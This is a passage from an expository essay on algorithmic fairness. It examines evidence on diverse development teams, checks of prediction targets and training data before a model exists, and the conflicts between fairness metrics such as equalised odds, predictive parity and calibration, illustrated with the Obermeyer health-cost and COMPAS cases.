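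Fazelpour and De-Arteaga argue that this result should not be used to judge diverse teams. The engineers worked alone, so they could not persuade colleagues. The researchers who ran the study had already fixed the task, the measure of error and the input variables, and had disguised the variables' names. The engineers therefore could not recognise a suspicious variable by its name or argue that a maths score was the wrong thing to predict. The task was also simple and narrowly defined, whereas research on groups suggests that diversity helps most with complex, open-ended tasks.

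The objection limits the result to engineers who work on problems that somebody else has defined, but Fazelpour and De-Arteaga accept that many engineers do work this way. In those conditions, the experiment gives a company little reason to expect that changing who writes the code will by itself make predictions less biased, and good reason to spend money on better data.

### Why averaging helps accuracy more than fairness

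Mixing engineers from different groups did have one advantage in the experiment. Engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, and the pattern was clearest for gender. Two men were more likely than a man and a woman to misjudge the same candidates in the same direction, so averaging the two men's predictions left more error in place.

To see why, consider the predictions that two models make for women. Each model has a bias, b, which is the amount by which it underrates women on average. The rest of its error varies from one woman to the next, with variance V. If this varying part has the same variance in both models and a correlation of r between them, the variance of the average is

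(V + V + 2rV) / 4 = V(1 + r) / 2.

Suppose each model's error has variance V = 100, and the errors of any two models have correlation r. If r is 1, the models make identical errors, and averaging two of them leaves the variance at 100. If r is 0.6, the variance falls to 80, and if r is 0, it falls to 50. Adding more people of the same kind doesn't remove the error their models share. With n models the variance is V(1 + (n − 1)r) / n, which approaches rV as n grows.

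Averaging two models does not remove a bias they share. If each underrates women by 8 points, so does their average. If one underrates them by 8 points and the other by 2, the average underrates them by 5, which is less biased than the first model but more biased than the second.

Mean squared error, the usual measure of accuracy, adds the squared bias, b², to the variance. In an invented example with a shared bias of 8 points, two men whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 would score 64 + 80 = 144, while a man and a woman with uncorrelated errors would score 64 + 50 = 114. The mixed pair is more accurate but still underrates women by the same 8 points. This shows how Cowgill and colleagues could find that mixing improved performance without finding that any group of engineers was less biased.

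A team also gets the benefit only if its members build separate models and combine them, and many teams build one model together instead. The hypertension tool combines four models, but they differ in their algorithms, not in who built them.

Press coverage did not keep the distinction. The VentureBeat headline *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias* ranks individuals, but the article reports that individuals were more or less equally biased.

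### Twenty-seven pairs of students

Magalhães and colleagues looked at an earlier stage of development, when people still have choices to make. They asked 54 software students, in 27 pairs, to set priorities for an AI system that would help a fictional bank assess credit risk and approve loans. Each pair discussed 24 user stories, short descriptions of a feature from a user's point of view. Eight promoted fair treatment, eight risked unfair treatment and eight were neutral. In one of the risky stories, the system would flag applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny.

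The pairs rated each story from 1 (do not implement) to 4 (high priority). Three reviewers from outside the research team had already sorted the stories into categories, which the students did not know. The researchers then compared 13 pairs in which at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+ with 14 pairs in which both identified as heterosexual.

| Average per pair | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Other pairs |
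|---|---|---|
| Risky stories rejected (rated 1), out of 8 | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Fair stories given top priority (rated 4), out of 8 | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Sum of these two | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Errors: fair stories rated 1 or risky stories rated 4 | 2.15 | 2.29 |

On average, the diverse pairs rejected almost one more risky story than the other pairs, but gave top priority to fewer fair ones. Their average combined score was 0.42 points higher out of a possible 16, a difference that would have disappeared if one diverse pair had scored six points lower.

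The gap in errors is even less reliable. The published averages correspond to 28 errors by the diverse pairs and 32 by the others. But the averages for the other pairs add up to 225 ratings of fair and risky stories, and 14 pairs rating 16 stories can produce only 224. Calculating the errors from the remaining figures gives 29 for the diverse pairs and 31 for the others, or 2.23 and 2.21 per pair, which reverses the order. This is an inference from rounded averages, but one or two miscounted ratings can reverse the difference, so it is not evidence that either group made fewer errors.

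The written explanations fit the researchers' interpretation better. Diverse pairs wrote more about inclusion and discrimination, and described reaching agreement through debate. The other pairs wrote more about project value and legal limits. But one diverse pair also mentioned increasing the bank's profit, and several of the other pairs rejected features they thought unethical.

"Promotes", in the paper's title, implies causation, which the study's design can't establish. The researchers formed pairs at random, but they decided after the task to compare them by sexual orientation, because it happened to divide the pairs into groups of similar size. Other characteristics were unevenly spread, so gender or work experience might explain part of the difference. The researchers ran no inferential tests, which estimate how easily chance alone could produce a result, because the sample was too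 small. They describe the figures as behavioural trends, not statistical generalisations.

The diverse pairs may also just have rated more strictly. Strict raters would reject more risky stories and give top priority to fewer fair ones, which is the pattern in the table. The published figures suggest that both groups rejected about equally few fair stories, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Ratings of the eight neutral stories would be a better check, but the results do not include them.

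The word "diversity" is also a problem here, because a pair of gay students would count as diverse even though its members are alike in the attribute that defines the groups. The comparison concerns whether LGBTQ people are present, which is closer to a normic concept of diversity than to a mixture.

Nobody built the bank's system, so even a large and well-tested difference would have supported only a claim about influence on early decisions. To support the claim in the title, researchers would need to choose the grouping and the main score in advance, recruit many more pairs, build working models from the pairs' choices, and test those models on applicants from different groups.

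### Being on the team and being heard

Working projects provide better evidence of how diversity influences a team's work. In *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) collected accounts from 25 professionals on four AI projects at a software company operating in Brazil and Portugal. They identified six roles that participants attributed to diversity: helping teams notice bias, encouraging empathy, drawing attention to systemic discrimination, making decisions more inclusive, combining different kinds of expertise, and acting as a general safeguard.

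The most useful accounts describe a decision that changed. On a project to translate sign language in real time, one participant recalled that having a deaf colleague led the team to reassess how people would interact with the system. Another said that having a deaf person on the project "completely changed the way we worked". Elsewhere, a participant described revising a data set to include people with vitiligo, which causes patches of skin to lose their colour, because standard models had failed to represent them.

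Either example could be developed into an influence claim that an outsider could check. For the data set, the evidence would be the record of who proposed the change and the two versions of the data. The team could also measure the model's errors on people with vitiligo before and after the change. That would support a narrower effect claim about what the change achieved, which one project can establish, but it wouldn't show that a less diverse team would have missed the problem.

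The interviews can't settle such questions. De Souza Santos and colleagues asked how diversity helps to identify and reduce bias, and they knew who the participants were. No participant described conflict or other drawbacks, although earlier research on software teams has found both. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have given socially desirable answers. The accounts are good evidence that this kind of influence is possible, but they don't reliably show how often it occurs.

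People can also be on a team without anyone listening to them. Contreras, Orsini and Özcan (2025), in *Effects of team diversity on individual performance and voice*, tested this in a three-month postgraduate research course. They placed students in seminar groups and then randomly assigned them to small teams within those groups. Without random assignment, people tend to choose colleagues like themselves, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a mixed team from the effect of who wanted to join one.

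*Do diverse teams work better?* (Contreras, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) describes teams of four students in seminars of about 16. Each team agreed on answers in private and then defended them in the seminar. In teams with a higher share of women, students who were not native English speakers felt more strongly that others heard them. In seminars with a higher share of women, academic performance improved, mainly among women who were native speakers. The benefit therefore depended on the format of the work as well as on who was present, and a membership list doesn't show the format.

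Women made up 80% of the students on the course. A typical team of four would have had about three women, so replacing the one man with a woman made the team less mixed by gender. The experiment is therefore evidence about having more women in a group, which "team diversity" describes only loosely. Feeling heard is also self-reported, and someone may feel heard in a meeting that changes nothing, so checking a claim about influence requires the meeting's minutes as well as a survey.

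Other research on diversity and performance has had mixed results. *Team diversity and individual performance* (2020), another field experiment, found no short-term effect of diversity on team performance. It found a small later benefit for individuals from mixing nationalities, but not from mixing genders or abilities. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga report that reviews pooling many studies find effects ranging from positive to slightly negative.

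Findings on diverse teams vary partly because researchers measure different things. Diverse groups may reach more correct answers while their members feel less comfortable and less certain. Over a long project, that discomfort can do damage, for example if a dominant group responds by keeping newcomers out. Diverse teams tend to do better when members share power fairly equally and leaders support people from marginalised groups. A team that adds one or two people without these conditions may give them little chance of succeeding.

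### Reasons for diverse teams that don't depend on measured bias

It is therefore a poor inference that a model is fair because the team that designed it is diverse. This is not an argument for uniform teams, but the better arguments for diverse teams don't rely on that inference.

A diverse design team may spot possible harms early, during problem formulation, when it can still change what the system is for, because people with different experience may know about different risks. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga discuss software that advises students on which courses to take. Part of that work can be treated as a prediction problem, but a human counsellor also reassures anxious students and encourages them to look beyond familiar subjects. This may matter especially to students who are the first in their family to attend university. Counsellors and student advocates on the team would be well placed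 to point out which part of the job the software should not take over.

Differences among team members can help even when they turn out to know the same things. Members of a uniform group tend to assume that the others share their information, so they leave things unsaid, and they feel pressure to agree. People who expect differences explain more and examine what they hear more critically. Researchers could test this argument at the planning stage by giving several teams the same brief and comparing the lists of harms they produce. The results would be evidence about the quality of the lists, but not about the fairness of a finished model.

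Bano and Zowghi (2026) similarly argue that when a system causes harm, investigators should ask who was missing from the decisions behind it. Almost half of the reported AI incidents they reviewed involved a problem of diversity or inclusion. This count can't show whether different teams would have prevented the incidents, because it includes no comparison with projects that went well. But it is a reason to ask who is missing while the team can still act on the answer.

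Another argument draws on epistemic injustice, the philosophical term for wrongs done to people as sources of knowledge, for instance when others undervalue, overlook or misrepresent what they say. Kaas and colleagues apply the idea to health care, where patients and clinicians often don't speak the same language as developers, who may build a distorted picture of patients' lives into a tool. Working with both groups from the start can reduce that harm, though Kaas and colleagues note that it does not guarantee an end to injustice. On this view, ignoring patients wrongs them even if the finished model has equal error rates. Evidence that the team took patients seriously has to come from how it treated what they said, and testing the model later cannot supply it.

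Diversity also bears on the separate matter of legitimacy, because people who bear the risks of a system have some claim to a say in whether and how others build it. For a public service, this may favour a panel that matches the population. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga argue that, in decisions about predicting reoffending in the United States, justice may require giving Black, Latinx and Indigenous communities more seats than their share of the population, because the criminal justice system has harmed them disproportionately.

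Hiring is an indirect way to meet that demand. An engineer from an affected community usually wasn't chosen by the community to represent it, and may disagree with much of it. Kaas and colleagues accept inclusive engagement with outside stakeholders as an alternative to a diverse project team. The diversity of a company's staff therefore doesn't show whether the company involves patients well, or at all.

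Fazelpour and De-Arteaga also warn against the "business case", the view that diversity is valuable only as far as it improves results. On this view, uniform teams are normal and people from marginalised groups must justify their presence by raising performance. A company that held this view might take Cowgill and colleagues' results as a reason to stop recruiting women, although the experiment had no bearing on equal access to jobs.

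If a community distrusts the authorities, involving some of its members may lead others in it to trust the system. This is welcome if the members' advice shaped the system, but there is a risk that the consultation was mostly for show and people trust the system without good reason. A supplier that cites participation should therefore be ready to produce the advice it received and its reasons for accepting or rejecting each part.

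## What can be checked before there is a model?

Once a team exists, it has to choose a problem, decide exactly what the system should predict, and obtain records to train it on. Each choice involves fairness claims that people can test with documents, counts and ordinary statistics before training begins.

### Choosing the problem

Leslie and colleagues describe a model used in children's social care to identify children at risk. Because the model's output covers only danger, social workers may concentrate on whether to take a child into care and give less thought to supporting the family. A team can check for this problem before building the model by listing what a social worker could do after each possible output, and by asking families and social workers what the list leaves out. In another of their examples, a chatbot replaces a medical helpline staffed by people, and some older or poorer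 patients can't use it. A survey of the helpline's callers would reveal this before anyone built the chatbot.

Such checks can refute factual claims, such as the claim that all callers can use an app, but they can't settle whether a purpose is acceptable. People may agree on every fact about live facial recognition at public events and still disagree about whether the police should use it.

### Choosing what to predict

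Developers often can't observe the thing they care about, such as a patient's need for care, so they choose a recorded quantity, called the target, to stand in for it. This choice implies the fairness claim that people with equal needs have the same target value on average, whichever group they belong to. To test this claim, an analyst needs the target, a separate measure of need and each person's group, but no model predictions.

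The story of the hospital that equated cost with need is based on a real case that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) investigated in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to find patients for a programme that offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration, and doctors reviewed those above the 55th.

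Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, costs and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, hypertension and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later had average costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. A developer who tested only how well the algorithm predicted costs would therefore have found little wrong.

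The researchers made two estimates of who would receive help if the algorithm tracked health better. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above that percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new algorithms that differed only in their target. Of the patients with the top 3% of scores, 14.1% were Black when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The second estimate better shows what a new target would achieve, because the simulation was designed to remove the health gap.

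Comparing the past costs of Black and White patients with the same number of chronic conditions would have revealed the fault at problem formulation. The Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower. The developers probably had the data for this comparison, since diagnoses were among the algorithm's inputs.

The shortfall in Black patients' costs appears only when the analyst compares equally ill patients. On average, Black patients cost 12% more than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540), but they also had 58% more active chronic conditions (1.90 against 1.20). Comparing average costs alone could wrongly suggest that a cost target favours Black patients.

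The right comparison can rule out a bad target early, but it doesn't establish which target is best, because the sickest patients aren't necessarily the ones whom extra nursing would help most. A count of conditions may also understate the needs of patients who rarely see a doctor, since they have fewer recorded diagnoses. After the study, the manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84%.

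*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives an example from the British benefits system. The Department for Work and Pensions wanted to flag fraudulent claims, but its target was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which includes honest mistakes. The department could have asked investigators to classify a sample of inaccurate claims, then compared the share that were fraudulent by age and disability. If mistakes were more common among disabled claimants and fraud was not, the department, by using this target, would have treated difficulty filling in a form as a sign of dishonesty.

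Coston also proposes a statistical test of whether a model predicts acceptable outcomes better than it predicts an unacceptable one, such as an applicant's race. The test needs a model, but the team can list the unacceptable outcomes beforehand. In a trial on university admissions, the test supported the model on gender but was inconclusive on race. Coston argues that if a model can't pass, its developers should return to problem formulation, because adjusting the model's outputs would leave a badly chosen task in place.

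### Checking the data

To test whether the data cover the people affected, an analyst only needs to compare each group's share of the records with its share of the people on whom the system will be used. Those people may differ from the general population. The comparison can refute a claim that the data are representative, but only for groups that the records identify. Leslie and colleagues describe a system that invites patients to cervical screening by selecting those recorded as female. It misses transgender men who need screening, and a count by recorded sex would not reveal the omission.

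A group's share of the training data may matter less to a model's fairness than people often assume. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed members of disadvantaged groups from the training data but kept them in the test data. They measured the gap between groups in the true positive rate, the share of actual positives that a model finds. Removing 80% of a group hardly changed the gap. Removing the whole group widened it significantly in only two of eight comparisons. The gap grew from 0.08 to 0.21 between men and women in income data and from 0.01 to 0.06 in chest images.

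This result probably depends on how similar the groups are. If the same inputs predict the outcome in the same way for everyone, a model can learn about one group from another. The result also doesn't justify a small test set, since the researchers could measure the gaps only because they had kept every group in theirs. Suppose a group makes up 2% of 42,000 patients, or 840 people. If a fifth of them develop hypertension and the developers reserve a fifth of the records for testing, the test will include about 34 cases from that group. If the model's true miss rate for such cases is 25%, the measured rate will typically differ from it by about 7 percentage points by chance.

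Missing values need to be counted separately for each group and each input. These counts can refute the claim that clinics recorded everyone equally well. In another of Leslie and colleagues' cases, a model advises doctors on which patients they can safely discharge. Poorer patients had shorter medical records because they had received less care, so the model rated them as lower risk and some could be sent home too soon. A count shows that records differ, but not why, or how much the difference will affect predictions. A missing blood test may mean that a doctor saw no need for it, or that the patient couldn't get time off work.

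Label quality is harder to check, because the analyst needs something more reliable than the label to compare it with. For the hypertension tool, nurses could take a random sample of patients in each group whose records show no hypertension and measure their blood pressure. If they found many more undiagnosed cases in one group, that would refute the claim that the labels are equally accurate across groups. The sample would still leave out anyone who didn't come to be measured.

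Checking the labels deserves more effort than it usually gets. When Ceccon and colleagues relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women in the income data as low earners, the gap in true positive rates rose from 0.08 to 0.21. Removing every woman raised it by the same amount. In the chest images, mislabelling a fifth raised the gap from 0.01 to 0.09. They conclude that leaving a group out may sometimes be better than including it with biased labels. Their figures support this only weakly, because most of the differences are small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

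Wrong labels did the most damage where the other inputs revealed group membership. An analyst can test for this by training a small classifier to predict the protected attribute from those inputs. Ceccon and colleagues score the classifier by how often it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than chance. It scored 0.93 for sex in the income data. In data on reoffending, it scored only 0.69 for race, and wrong labels had no significant effect on the gap there. A high score for sex shows that a model could still infer sex after that column is deleted, but it doesn't prove that the model will discriminate.

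The analyst should also calculate each group's base rate. This can refute an assumption that the groups have the outcome equally often, and it shows which fairness measures are likely to conflict. In the reoffending data that Chouldechova (2017) analysed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, the recorded rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. When base rates differ, an imperfect model can't have both equal error rates across the groups and positive predictions that are correct equally often in each. The calculation can't show whether the difference in recorded rates comes from the groups' behaviour or from the police arresting one group more readily.

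### Who has a label?

Sometimes a past decision determines whether a person has a label. A bank knows whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. In other cases, the past decision is the label. Coston cites St George's Medical School in London, whose algorithm learned from earlier admissions decisions to screen out women and people from racial minorities.

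In medicine, whether a patient has a label often depends on follow-up. *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* (Obra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 690 clinical decision instruments from the website MDCalc. These are scores and rules that clinicians use to diagnose patients, predict outcomes or choose treatments. Race or ethnicity was a predictor in 13 (1.9%), and the outcome depended on follow-up in 177 (26%). For 70 of those 177, researchers had to contact at least some patients by telephone or in person, which is harder when patients have no reliable phone or transport or speak another language. The developers of one rule for head injuries excluded patients they couldn't reach.

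Race as an input has attracted much scrutiny, and a reader can find it in the list of predictors. Dependence on follow-up was almost 14 times as common as race in this collection, but finding it requires reading how the developers established the outcome. Neither feature proves that an instrument is unfair, and Obra and colleagues note that race adjustments can sometimes correct for poorer data about one group. They examined published descriptions of how developers built the instruments, not the underlying data or the accuracy for each group, so their figures show where bias could enter but don't measure how often it did.

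The study also shows why a claim of coverage must specify the people affected. Obra and colleagues compared the participants, who were 73% White and 55% male, with the US population, partly because the instruments' papers and MDCalc don't consistently state which patients an instrument is for. An instrument developed for use in another country might look unrepresentative by this standard even if its participants match the patients it is for.

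An analyst can check follow-up by counting how many people in each group have a known outcome. Suppose researchers enrol 200 patients from one group and reach 140, of whom 28 have developed the condition. The base rate among those reached is 20%. The rate for all 200 is 14% if none of the other 60 developed the condition, and 44% if all of them did. The analyst can use the counts to refute a claim that follow-up was equally complete for every group, but researchers would have to find more of the missing patients to narrow that range.

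### Representative data, unequal errors

A model can treat groups differently even if its training data pass all five checks. In an invented example, the affected population and the 1,000 records are both 80% group A and 20% group B. No values are missing, every label is correct, everyone has a label, and the base rates are equal. The model's only input is whether a patient has a high body mass index, and it warns everyone who does.

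| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 800 | 200 |
| Developed hypertension | 160 (20%) | 40 (20%) |
| Correct warnings | 128 | 20 |
| Missed cases | 32 (20% of cases) | 20 (50% of cases) |
| False warnings | 64 (10% of healthy patients) | 16 (10% of healthy patients) |

The model misses half the cases in group B and a fifth of those in group A, because hypertension in group B more often occurs without a high body mass index. Doubling the number of similar records from group B wouldn't help. In both groups, most patients with a high index develop hypertension and most of the others don't, so predicting hypertension only for patients with a high index already produces the fewest errors. The developers need another input that identifies the missed patients.

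With one input, an analyst could find the problem by tabulating that input against the outcome for each group. The hypertension tool combines 20 inputs, and nobody can read its error rates off such tables. So a sound claim about the data can't establish a claim about the model, though it makes the later test more informative. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiment with engineers, biased training data caused most of the bias in predictions. This is a good reason to check the data early, but not to skip the test.

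### Fixing the measure in advance

Before training, the team can also write down how it will judge the model. *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) found 62 fairness metrics in 41 studies. A supplier that chooses among them afterwards can pick one that makes the model look acceptable, just as it can with standards of team diversity. If an unfair model had a 10% chance of passing each of ten independent measures, it would have a 65% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real measures overlap, so the chance would usually be lower, but a supplier that can also choose the groups and thresholds has more chances to pass.

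Coston draws on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severe testing, in which a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would probably have exposed a flaw. When a supplier picks the measure after seeing the results, a buyer can't tell whether the model could have failed. A dated record removes much of that doubt, especially if someone outside the team holds a copy. It should name the groups, the measure, how the warning threshold will be set, and the tolerance (the largest gap the team will accept).

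The data checks help with these choices. Matos and colleagues argue that measures based on outcome labels make sense if the team accepts the recorded outcomes as fair, while measures that ignore labels may suit cases where the records reflect unequal care. The counts also show whether a test can detect a gap larger than the tolerance. A group of only 34 cases is too small to test a tolerance of 2 points, so the team needs more records or must say that it can't test the claim for that group.

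Coston concedes that suitable limits are often hard to specify in advance, and a team may learn during development that its first choice of measure was poor. The team can change the measure if it records the date and the reason and also reports the result on the original measure.

A measure chosen early can still be the wrong one. For example, equal accuracy in predicting costs would have been the wrong measure for the health-cost algorithm. The record should therefore include the reason for choosing the target and the comparison of equally ill patients that supports that choice.

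## Which statistical measures can be calculated at which stage?

A team that chooses its fairness measure before training must still wait to calculate it, and the length of the wait depends on the measure. Some measures require only a count of predictions, while others also require a record of who later fell ill. For patients in a working clinic, that record may not exist for months.

A hypothetical tool predicts which patients will fall ill within six months and flags those at high risk. Its developers test it on old records of 1,000 patients from group A, 300 of whom fell ill, and 1,000 from group B, 200 of whom did.

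| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fell ill, flagged | 240 | 160 |
| Fell ill, not flagged | 60 | 40 |
| Stayed well, flagged | 105 | 120 |
| Stayed well, not flagged | 595 | 680 |

The true positive rate, the share of ill patients whom the tool flags, is 80% in both groups. The false positive rate, the share of healthy patients whom it flags, is 15% in both. But the tool flags 34.5% of group A and only 28.0% of group B, and 69.6% of its flags are correct in group A, compared with 57.1% in group B. A supplier could truthfully say that the tool has the same error rates in both groups, even though a flag is less reliable for patients in group B.

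### Five measures and what they require

In the formulas below, Ŷ = 1 means the tool flags a patient, and Y = 1 means the patient falls ill. R is the risk score before anyone applies a threshold, and G is the patient's group. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) is the probability of a flag among patients in group a.

Statistical parity requires equal shares of flags:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

The formula does not use outcomes, so a tester needs only the predictions and each patient's group. This also makes it easy to game. Kaas and colleagues give the example of a hiring system hard-coded to select one woman for every man. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, add that an organisation could pass by choosing qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other. They also object that even a perfect predictor fails when groups differ in their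 outcomes.

Their alternative is equalised odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 1 and y = 0

A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires the equality only for y = 1. A perfect predictor satisfies both. The tester needs outcome labels for everyone, including the patients the tool didn't flag.

Checking only half of equalised odds can be badly misleading. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) compares ways of correcting models that predict deaths among hospital patients. Reweighting the training data brought false positive rates close to zero in every ethnic group because the corrected model flagged few people. Its median true positive rates across ethnic groups were about 15% to 45%, compared with roughly 70% to 96% for the original model and the other corrections.

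Predictive parity requires flags to be right equally often:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b)

To check predictive parity, the tester needs labels only for flagged patients, 625 of the 2,000 in the invented test. When someone has to follow up each patient to get a label, this takes less work than checking equalised odds.

Calibration within groups concerns the scores themselves:

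P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r, for every score r and every group g

Under the definition of calibration in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016), 30% of the patients in each group to whom the tool assigns a 30% risk should fall ill. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a looser definition, in which patients with the same score must have the same risk in every group, but that risk need not equal the score. To check either, the tester needs scores, labels for everyone and enough patients at each level of risk.

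Clinical researchers often report only whether the average prediction matches the average outcome. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026), the ratio of observed to expected cases was 1.00 for Black, White, female and male patients, but the typical error at individual levels of risk was somewhat larger for Black patients (0.015, against 0.008 to 0.012 in the other groups). Overestimates at some levels can cancel underestimates at others, so the ratio alone doesn't show that predictions are calibrated within each group.

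Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness*, asks what would have happened to the same person in another group:

P(Ŷ[G←a] = 1 | X = x, G = a) = P(Ŷ[G←b] = 1 | X = x, G = a)

X is the rest of the patient's record. Ŷ[G←b] is the prediction the patient would have received if they had belonged to group b and everything affected by group membership had changed accordingly.

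Kusner and colleagues illustrate the idea with car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets premiums by car colour alone will overcharge members of that race, even though it doesn't use race as an input. In a simple linear model, the insurer can remove the unfairness by including race, which lets it separate the two reasons for buying a red car.

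That conclusion depends on a causal model, a diagram with equations that specify what influences what. Hardt and colleagues show that different causal structures can produce identical statistics for predictions, outcomes and groups, so no test on those statistics can distinguish the structures. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone also has to decide which alternative worlds are relevant. For example, they must decide whether a patient would have lived in the same street and had the same job if she had belonged to another ethnic group. Two teams could answer differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same tool.

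With an agreed causal model, however, a team can start checking counterfactual fairness during preprocessing, before training anything. Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only inputs that the protected attribute doesn't influence, so the team can check its list of inputs against the causal diagram. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that the criterion largely amounts to statistical parity. For example, if nothing else in the causal model influences group membership, inputs that don't depend on the group have the same distribution in every group, and so do the flags based on them. Under that assumption, the gap between 34.5% and 28.0% would refute a claim that a tool built in this way is counterfactually fair.

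| Measure | What it needs | Earliest stage with old records | Earliest time with live patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flags and groups | Model training, from the first prototype | Once there are enough flags |
| Equalised odds | Flags, groups and labels for everyone | Model training | Six months after the predictions |
| Predictive parity | Flags, groups and labels for flagged patients | Model training | Six months after the predictions |
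| Calibration within groups | Scores, groups and labels for everyone | Model training | Six months after the predictions |
| Counterfactual fairness | Groups, inputs and a causal model | Preprocessing, if no input depends on the group; otherwise model training | Once there are predictions |

Figures from the training stage usually overstate how well a model performs, because they are calculated on the same records used to train it. A buyer should therefore rely on results from testing and validation, for which developers set aside separate records. All four statistical measures become available together at that stage, and the timing differs between them only once the tool is in use.

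The threshold can also delay a result, because statistical parity, equalised odds and predictive parity all depend on it, and a hospital may set its own during implementation, after the developers have finished testing. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared 117 models that read chest X-rays from one hospital. At a shared threshold, false positive rates differed significantly between racial groups. AUROC, the chance that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it, did not differ significantly between the groups for any model. AUROC and calibration don't depend on a threshold, so developers can calculate them before the hospital chooses one.

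### Why the measures conflict

The invented tool satisfies equalised odds but fails both statistical parity and predictive parity. This conflict follows from the different base rates, so better engineering can't fix it unless the tool becomes perfect.

Let p be a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate. The share of the group that the tool flags is

p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

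If the groups have equal error rates, the difference between their shares of flags is

(p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR) = 0.10 × 0.65 = 0.065,

or 6.5 percentage points. It disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the tool flags ill and healthy patients equally often, in which case its flags are useless.

For predictive parity, let PPV be the share of flags that are right. Each right flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. In a group of N patients there are p × N × TPR right flags and (1 − p) × N × FPR wrong ones, so

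FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

Chouldechova derives the same equation. If two groups have equal PPV and equal TPR but different base rates p, then p/(1 − p) differs between them. Their false positive rates must therefore differ too, unless the tool produces no false positives or finds no cases.

A hospital could try to fix the invented tool by giving group B its own threshold.

| | Ill patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Share of group flagged | Flags that are right |
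|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 15% | 34.5% | 69.6% |
| Group B, original threshold | 80% | 15% | 28.0% | 57.1% |
| Group B, higher threshold | 64% | 7% | 18.4% | 69.6% |
| Group B, lower threshold | 85% | 21.9% | 34.5% | 49.3% |

With the higher threshold, flags are equally reliable in both groups, but the tool misses 72 ill patients in group B instead of 40. With the lower threshold, it flags equal shares of both groups and finds ten more of group B's cases, but also raises 55 more false flags. The hospital has to decide which of these errors does more harm, because the formulas can't determine that.

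Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for scores. Suppose a tool is calibrated within groups and gives ill patients an average score of x and healthy patients an average of y. Calibration means that the scores in each group add up to the number of ill patients, so

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, and therefore y = p(1 − x)/(1 − p).

If ill patients in both groups average a score of 0.6, healthy patients average 0.17 in group A and 0.10 in group B. The averages can match for both ill and healthy patients only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, with every ill patient scoring 1 and every healthy patient scoring 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a tool can nearly satisfy all the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to doctors and judges as well as to software.

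These proofs came out of a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica compared the tool's scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants as low risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that the tool's ratings were about equally reliable for both races. ProPublica's figures support this, since 63% of higher-risk ratings were correct for Black defendants and 59% for White defendants.

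Both sides had measured something real. Because recorded rates of reoffending differed by race, a tool about equally reliable for both races had to have unequal error rates. Chouldechova calculated that equalising false positive rates while keeping reliability equal would have meant missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. She suggests that, at least in some cases, it may be better to give up predictive parity (equal reliability), because unequal error rates mean harsher penalties for people who did nothing to deserve them.

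### Labels that arrive late

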